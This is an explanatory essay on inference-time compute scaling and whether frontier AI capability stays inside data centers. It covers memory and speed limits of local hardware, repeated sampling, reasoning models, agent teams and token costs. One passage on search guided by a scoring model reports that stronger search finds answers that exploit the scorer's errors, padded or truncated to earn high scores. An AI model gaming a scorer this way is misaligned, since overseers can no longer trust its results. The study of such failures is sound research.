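# Whether inference-time compute scaling keeps frontier AI capability inside data centers

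## The question and the terms it needs

Inference scaling means improving an AI system's results by using more computation each time someone runs it. Since late 2024 it has been one of the main ways to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models reason at length before they answer, try a problem many times, or work on it for hours. All of this requires chips, most of which are in data centers. Meanwhile, several developers publish capable models that anyone can download and keep.

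Does downloading a model still give a person frontier capability if the best results need huge amounts of computation for every task? Frontier capability here means the best performance of any publicly available model at the time. The downloaded model may match the frontier on a large server but fall well short of it on a home computer.

Where a model runs determines who controls its use. A company that runs a model for users can verify their identities, monitor their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. When a model runs on a person's own machine, only the owner decides how it is used. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can remove safeguards more easily from a downloaded model, and that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing it.

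### Models, tokens and weights

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of an English word. Companies charge for the input tokens a customer sends and the output tokens the model generates, often at different rates. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that computation has, in effect, become the currency for buying access to language models.

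A model is a long list of numbers. Developers call them weights or parameters, and use "parameters" when counting them. During training, an algorithm sets these numbers by running the model on enormous quantities of text and adjusting the weights a little wherever the output is wrong. Running the finished model is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, so the same file works for one question or a billion.

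An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Most developers of these models withhold the training data and training code, and some attach conditions to the licence, so the models are not fully open source, though people often call them that. The missing data and code hardly matter to someone who only wants to run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests.

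Developers train a reasoning model to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then defends that answer line by line. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues, and settles on the coffee bean. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from customers but charges for them as output, so a short reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

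An agent is a model that works in a loop. It uses a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Each result becomes further input to the model, which is one reason agents use so many tokens. Scaffolding is the software that connects the model to its tools. It often runs on the user's laptop while the model runs in a data center, so the agent looks local even though the heavy computation happens elsewhere.

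### Computation paid once and computation paid at every use

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a leading model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, by Bengio and colleagues' account, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays this once, before release, and everyone who downloads the weights can use the model without paying for its training. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) makes this point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* about models whose ability comes entirely from pre-training.

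Unlike training compute, run-time compute is needed again for every task, and whoever runs the model has to supply it. The amount can also be adjusted to the task. Ord notes that someone can use a thousand times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a tenfold increase in the scale of pre-training raises the compute needed for every answer, including easy ones.

The word "inference" can be misleading because developers also run models to train other models. For example, they may have a reasoning model produce thousands of worked solutions and then train its successor on the good ones. A revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) therefore separates inference during training from inference at deployment. This distinction matters to anyone who downloads a model, because the weights already incorporate the results of any inference the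 developer used in training, but the user must supply the computation that a task needs at deployment.

Running models already took most of the world's AI computing before inference scaling, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* observed in February 2024. The main reason then was the number of users. Inference scaling adds a second reason, since each task can use more computing.

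The change is usually dated to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 and released a preview. Researchers had already studied the trade-off between training computation and run-time computation (Ord cites work from 2021 and 2023), but OpenAI was the first leading company to give the public a model built around it. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose with more training by trial and reward, and also with more time spent on each question. On a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%.

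Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on the day the company announced o1 that the model thinks for seconds and that OpenAI wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks, at a higher cost. The web page *o1* (2024) reproduces his post.

### The fit test and the finish test

"It runs locally" can mean that a model starts up on a given machine or that it completes the work there. A model that does the first may still fail at the second.

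To pass the fit test, the model must fit in the machine's memory. The sum is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 33 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for publishing weights, it needs 66 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs about 16.5 gigabytes and fits on the card, with some room left for the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text processed so far.

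Other models are far too large for such a card. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has been open for anyone to download since November 5, 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is close to the frontier on at least some measures. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at a computer's command line, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, it came only 13th among all models in Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, reports these results and gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Even at 4 bits, it would take 44 RTX 5090s to hold the weights alone.

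Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a fraction of a model's parameters for each token. It uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, which makes it much faster than its full size would suggest. This doesn't help it pass the fit test, because the next token may use different parameters, so all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory.

A machine passes the finish test if it completes the task in useful time. Generation time is the number of tokens the task needs divided by the number the machine generates per second. An agent that must write a million tokens takes about five and a half hours at 50 tokens per second and more than two days at 5. Neither figure includes time spent reading input or waiting for tools.

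Inference scaling mostly affects the finish test. If one attempt at a problem takes three minutes on a home machine, a thousand attempts run one after another take 50 hours. They can all use the same copy of the weights, so the memory problem hardly changes. A home machine can run some of the attempts at the same time, but a data center can spread all of them over many chips and finish within minutes.

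An owner can also do better on one test by doing worse on the other. If the model doesn't fit in memory, the owner can keep most of the weights on a disk and read them in as needed. The model will then run, but disks are so much slower than memory that long tasks become impractical.

How quickly a model must answer to be useful depends on the user. A programmer who uses a model as an assistant wants a reply in seconds or minutes, while someone with a single important problem might leave a machine running for a week. Whether a machine is fast enough also depends on how many people it serves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that household hardware cannot efficiently run frontier models at large scale, and that popular models need thousands of chips. That is true of a service with thousands of customers, but it does not settle what one machine can do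 for its owner.

### Four places a model can run

| Place | The machine | Models that can run there | Who can monitor and refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card | One gaming card in a home computer, with memory of up to about 32 gigabytes | Small open-weight models | The owner |
| Large-memory workstation | A desktop machine with up to a few hundred gigabytes of memory | Medium-sized open-weight models, and some large ones after quantization | The owner |
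| Rented or owned servers | Data-center chips that a user rents from a cloud company or an organisation buys | Any open-weight model, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro's size | The owner or renter; a cloud company can refuse a customer but usually does not see the requests |
| The developer's own service | The developer's data centers, which users reach through an app or an API | Whatever the developer offers, including closed models | The developer, request by request |

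Local hardware means the consumer card and the workstation, which a person or a small office might own. Users normally can't choose which of the four places a closed model runs in, but they can run an open-weight model in any place where it passes the fit test.

Capability can stay inside data centers without staying under the developer's control. Someone who rents a server and loads Kimi K3.1 Pro onto it is using a data center, but Moonshot AI can't see what happens there. The cloud company knows who is paying and for how many chips. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises the possibility of requiring cloud companies to track very large uses of inference compute. It concedes that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the company would have to learn something about what the computation was for. Some firms also host open-weight models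 and sell access to them by the token. These firms are themselves providers, and they can monitor use and refuse requests just as a developer can.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these facts. Ord expects inference scaling to make open weights less important, both as a benefit and as a risk, because people who download a model would still have to pay for the computation. In the first version of his paper, he wrote that such models could become "much less valuable" to their users. In the revised version, which the research organisation GovAI published in October 2025, he changed "much" to "somewhat".

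The other expectation is that frontier capability reaches local hardware anyway, after a delay. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Ahmad Osman, the founder of Osmantic, forecast in a 2026 talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, which was among the largest open-weight models at the time of the talk. He meant a future, more efficient model, since GLM 5.2's own weights would not fit on the card.

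## How extra computation at run time improves answers

The simplest way to use more computation on a task is to let the model write more before it answers. A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it generates, so a one-line reply leaves little room for a calculation with many steps. If the model writes out its intermediate results, later tokens can build on them, and the model can catch a mistake and try another approach.

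A chart that accompanied OpenAI's announcement of o1 plots the model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the high-school exam on which it scored 74%, against the computation spent on each question. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis, but Ord, in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads it as covering a factor of almost exactly 100, over which accuracy rises from roughly 20% to roughly 80%. He found nearly the same rise for Anthropic's first reasoning model, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI 1. But with some models and tests, the score levels off below 80% or climbs more slowly.

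The points on the chart lie close to a straight line, but the computation axis is logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 30 percentage points, so each further gain of that size took ten times as much additional computation as the one before. On a machine that needs one minute for a short attempt, the first tenfold increase adds nine minutes, the second an hour and a half, and the third fifteen hours.

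Many current models have a setting that controls how much computation they use on a task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports results from SciUniverse, a test in which models operate largely automated laboratories. The top three entries all ran at the "xhigh" setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 45.3%.

Newer models also need fewer tokens to reach the same score. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached that score at low effort with about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the number of tokens. Still, a task that needs a very long chain of reasoning from one model may need a fairly short one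 from its successor.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Instead of one long attempt, a model can make many separate ones. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question produces different answers. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time. Ten attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one correct answer, 45 attempts give it 90%, and 100 give it more than 99%. If it solves the problem only once in a thousand tries, it needs about 2,300 attempts to reach 90%.

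However, someone with 100 answers, five of them right, still has to find one of the five. Picking at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Tests may identify a working computer program, and software such as Lean can check whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. Without such a check, one option is to choose the most common answer. This works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 20% of the time, extra attempts make this method more likely to choose a wrong answer.

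In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated up to 10,000 answers per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from public software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The projects' own tests can check a proposed fix, but a programmer with a new bug may have no test that detects it, so the gain in everyday work could be smaller.

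The researchers also used MATH, a set of competition problems, without an automatic checker that a user could rely on. For the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to select one answer per problem, either by voting or with a scoring model, a model trained to rate answers. Over the same hundredfold increase in attempts, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

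Coverage on MATH probably overstates what the models can do, because many of the answers are small whole numbers that a model can guess by luck. Coverage for Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The model probably did not reason its way to all of those correct answers.

Separate attempts do save time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared lengthening one chain of reasoning, from 1,024 tokens up to 8,192, with holding a vote among several chains. It tested both on MATH problems with s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The single chain used fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. A chip can work on several chains at once, whereas each token in a single chain can be generated only after the one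 before it.

### Why the returns are usually logarithmic

For a 15.9% success rate and 250 attempts, the formula gives practically 100%, far above the 56% that DeepSeek's model achieved. The results differ because the formula applies to one problem at a time, while 15.9% is an average over problems of very different difficulty. The spread in difficulty also explains the shape of the curve. For example, a test might have four equally large groups of problems, which a model solves 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time.

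| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase adds 23 to 25 points, because it brings roughly one more group within reach. The curve flattens when the groups run out. It would flatten sooner if the test also contained problems that the model never solves, since more attempts don't help when p is zero. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, even the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. The researchers suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

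For most of the models and tasks tested, the formula coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b) fits the measured curves well, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve often looks like a straight line over several orders of magnitude when plotted on a logarithmic axis. The fit was noticeably worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

This arithmetic explains the o1 chart only by analogy, because one long chain of reasoning is not a series of independent attempts. But a test that mixes problems needing ten, a hundred and a thousand steps would produce much the same curve. Whatever the cause, steady gains that depend on exponentially growing inputs can't continue forever, as Ord pointed out in February 2026 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

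### Search guided by a scoring model

A scoring model can also rate unfinished answers, so that the system drops a bad line of reasoning early instead of finishing it. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of doing this on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. To train the scoring model, they had the language model complete partial solutions many times and counted how often the results were correct. The score at each step therefore estimates the chance that the solution will reach a correct answer.

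The baseline, best-of-N, generates N complete answers and uses the scores to choose one. Beam search generates N possible first steps, keeps the highest-scoring fraction, writes several continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search modifies beam search by writing a few steps beyond each candidate step and using the score at that point to rate the candidate.

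With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 answers, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst for the same amount of computation. Snell and colleagues attribute this to errors in the scoring model. The more strongly a search optimizes for high scores, the more often it finds solutions that exploit these errors, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or cut down to one or two. On easy questions, increasing beam search's budget lowered accuracy.

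They also trained the model to revise its own work, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Each round of revision raised accuracy a little, even well beyond four rounds. But the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so a vote or the scoring model still had to pick the best version. Using the whole compute budget for successive revisions worked best on easy questions, while hard ones usually needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts.

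The researchers could match or nearly match best-of-N with a quarter of the computation by choosing the method to suit each question's difficulty. That figure leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty, for which they generated 2,048 answers per question. A practical system would need to make that estimate with much less computation. None of the search methods made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

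### Exchanging run-time computation for training

If extra thinking can replace a larger model, a modest machine could make up for its size with patience. Snell and colleagues tested this by comparing their model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered only once. They gave both models the same total computation for training and use together. Under this rule, the smaller model may multiply its computation per question by

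M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R

where M is the ratio of the models' sizes, here 14, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in pre-training. If people use the model little, with R at 0.16, the small model can spend about 258 times as much on each question. If they use it heavily, with R at 22, it can spend only about 16 times as much. The small model generally won on easy and medium questions, and more clearly when R was low. The large model tended to win on hard questions and under heavy use.

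Someone who downloads a model is at the far end of this scale, because only the computation used to run the models counts. The small model therefore gets only 14 times its usual computation. On hard questions, this favours the large model if the person's hardware has enough memory to run it.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made a more general estimate in 2023. As Ord summarises it, ten times more computation at run time can improve performance by the same amount as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, but the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. In his own calculations, Ord treats 1,000 times more run-time computation as equivalent to 100 times more training, a rate he takes from Epoch AI and a 2021 study of the board game Hex. That is about 4.6 times more training for each tenfold increase at run time, which is within the 2023 range. These estimates are several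 years old, and current models reason in ways that the systems studied then did not.

### What reinforcement learning contributes

Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to work through problems at length. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful reasoning more likely. As with pre-training, anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit. How large is that benefit if the user doesn't have the computing power to run long chains of reasoning?

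In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord describes an earlier comparison of a reasoning model with the model it was built from. Reinforcement learning improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but in his view most of the gain came from the trained model's ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

He then compares this chart's two halves, the second of which plots o1's accuracy against the computation spent on reinforcement learning. Its line is half as steep, with a hundredfold increase taking o1 from about 33% to about 66%. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so a rise from 20% to 80% would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more computation at run time. A chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, the successor to o1, is consistent with this: accuracy rose from about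 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. Ord also notes that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to get the same results, although o3 had received roughly ten times as much of this training.

Companies accepted such a poor trade-off because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. Ord gives the example of a developer whose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about a tenth, yet it can cut the tokens in every later answer by two thirds. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra training compute were nearly exhausted and that further improvement would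 have to come from longer reasoning.

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, but it gave little weight to the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from slopes read off a few points on charts without numbers on the axis. Better training algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a study in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small share of the cost. Epoch AI expects the cost of reaching any given level of capability to keep falling.

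According to the reply, reinforcement learning also enables models to do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of run-time computation, so no exchange rate can cover those tasks. In the repeated-attempts formula, p is zero for such a task before the training, and the chance of success stays at zero for any k until reinforcement learning raises p.

Ord's ratio is too uncertain to rely on, since it comes mostly from one company's models on one kind of mathematics exam. Both sides accept that a downloaded reasoning model gives its best results only if the machine can generate long outputs in reasonable time, and this matters more to the owner of a home machine than the ratio does. If Epoch AI is right about better training, the same weights will need fewer tokens, which will help local machines.

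### Agents and teams of agents

Tools can give a model new information, which longer reasoning can't provide. An agent can look up a fact instead of guessing, or run the code it has just written and use the error message to correct its next attempt.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a single agent eventually runs out of room. Moonshot AI's announcement of Agent Swarm, a Kimi feature that uses up to 100 agents, gives the example of an agent that surveys a hundred companies. As its context fills, the system has to summarise earlier material, which loses detail and degrades later reasoning. In a team, each agent reads its own share and passes on only its conclusions. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% with one agent and 78.4% with a team. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* cites these scores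 from Moonshot AI's own technical report, which also reports a speedup of up to 4.5 times on WideSearch, a different search test.

Other tasks are harder to divide among agents. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps in which a step can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. If a task has 100 equally long steps and its longest chain of dependent steps contains 20 of them, even an unlimited number of agents can finish it at most five times as fast as one agent.

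Ord has estimated how much efficiency a team of agents loses in practice. As Clark reports, a team of four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to get the same result, but each member used only half as many as the single agent, so the team could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. In general, using n agents is equivalent to giving one agent n^λ times as many tokens, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that additional agents mainly increase speed, and that their benefit on harder problems fades very quickly and may stop altogether, though he concedes that the experimental data are sparse.

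### Proofs, software and research

Large teams of AI agents have produced striking results in mathematics, where a program can check the work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, according to the company's article *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

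Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, and the agents' job was to put the proofs into a form that a computer could check. This work suits a team of agents unusually well because a long proof breaks up into many smaller statements, and the checker accepts or rejects each one without human review.

Teams of agents have also found new results. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) puts the number at about 10,000.

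Suppose Axiom Math's team had 24 agents, all working for the full 24 days. One agent at home, running at the same speed, would need 576 days to repeat all their work. But agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and by Ord's estimate 24 of them achieve only as much as one agent given 5 to 9 times the tokens. A single agent would therefore need roughly four to seven months for a similar project, assuming that the home machine runs an equally good model just as fast and that the agent can keep track of the whole project. Even then, few people would wait that long for something a data center delivers in under a month.

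Software falls between proofs and tasks with no checker. Tests can show that a function returns the right value, but not that a product is pleasant to use or easy to maintain. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls the result a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Cursor then returned to a task that its earlier swarm had struggled with, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation alone.

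Researchers may not know whether an idea is valuable until they run an expensive experiment. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only about 60%. Experiments also need chips and people's attention, so these figures don't isolate the effect of extra reasoning. But they suggest that when ideas must be checked outside the model, a larger token budget may mostly produce more untested ideas.

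## How many tokens long tasks use, and whether costs are rising

Fixing one problem in a software project can take an AI agent millions of tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with four runs per issue. On average, an issue took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a programming puzzle answered in one reply without tools. At those ratios, if an agent run used 3 million tokens, the conversation would use about 2,500 and the puzzle about 900.

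Hard reasoning questions fall in between. Published tests usually allow up to 64,000 tokens for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, and up to a million for a FrontierMath problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues raised these limits to 5 million and 10 million in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Scores on both tests kept improving well beyond the usual limits. The extra tokens did little to raise scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

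Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take an AI agent more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested model needed, across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Its rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour, and billions for a week.

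These round figures climb faster than AISI's fitted curve, in which tokens grow with human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. On that curve, a 40-hour task needs at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which suggests tens or hundreds of millions for a working week. One of AISI's examples fits the curve well. Every model given fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour, failed at a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The other example used more tokens per human hour. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. If that means three 40-hour weeks, the model used up to about 8 million tokens per human hour.

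The time a human would need is a much poorer guide to token use on any single task. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the issues that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. When the same agent worked on the same issue several times, the run with the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run with the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the next fewest and then levelled off. In the high-token runs, the agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

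Teams of agents use far more tokens. If 24 agents each wrote 50 tokens per second without a break for 24 days, the length of Axiom Math's proof project, they would write about 2.5 billion tokens in total. Real agents write less because they spend time waiting for tools, but they also read, and reading accounts for most of an agent's tokens.

### Why agents read far more than they write

A language model doesn't remember one request when it receives the next. At every turn, the scaffolding therefore sends it the whole history again: the instructions, the model's earlier output and the results from its tools. If an agent starts with c tokens of context and adds d tokens per turn, then over T turns it reads

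T·c + d·T(T − 1) ÷ 2

tokens. Take an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn, of which it writes 400 and its tools supply the rest. After 50 turns it has written 20,000 tokens and read 2.95 million. After 100 turns it has read 10.9 million, nearly four times as many. Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but in this calculation the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

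The growth slows once the context becomes too long and the scaffolding replaces older material with a summary, which McFadyen and colleagues set to happen at 130,000 tokens. After that, each turn's input stays below a ceiling, so the total rises roughly linearly with the number of turns.

Real coding sessions look much like the example. For *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on data-center chips. In the replays with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and the median reply had 413 tokens. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

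Most of that input is text the server has already processed. If the server still has the KV cache from the previous turn, it only has to process the new text. In the 50-turn example, 96% of the input tokens are repeats. Providers charge much less for these cached tokens than for new ones, but there are so many of them that their total cost is still significant. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cached tokens were the largest part of the cost at every stage of the work, even though each output token cost dozens of times as much as a cached one.

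Total token counts therefore overstate the computation that agents need. A million cached tokens require far less computation than a million newly written ones, provided the machine has enough memory to keep the cache. Caching also saves less when an agent starts sub-agents for side tasks, because each begins with a fresh context.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, runs each AI agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

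chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It isn't the time the agent spends working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor do a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them separately.

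GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

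However, equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

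METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to treating 27 hours as the length of an ordinary assignment an agent can handle, but it matters less for comparing what different models spend on the same tasks.

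### Ord's estimate of the cost per hour

A model's time horizon also depends on its token budget. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If developers reach longer horizons mainly by spending more, agents could become too expensive to use at their full ability.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, to get an hourly rate he could compare with an engineer's pay. He used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money available per task. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR often keeps its agents running long after they have stopped improving.

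Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every fixed hourly rate appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that touched the model's curve, and he calls the point of contact the model's sweet spot. He marked the model's limit where the curve's slope had fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

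At their most cost-effective task lengths, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks approached the models' limits, reaching $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, half of which it failed. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord considered moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

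These are only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier. METR had also based its price estimates for OpenAI's newer models on the price of o1, an expensive model, so Ord warned that the newer models' true costs might be several times lower.

Ord's method has a more basic problem. The dollar amounts on METR's chart are limits on what an agent may spend on any one task. Raising the limit from $10 to $20 doesn't affect a task the agent finishes for $1, but it may let the agent complete a few much longer tasks, which raises the fitted time horizon. Ord then divides the budget needed for, say, a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours.

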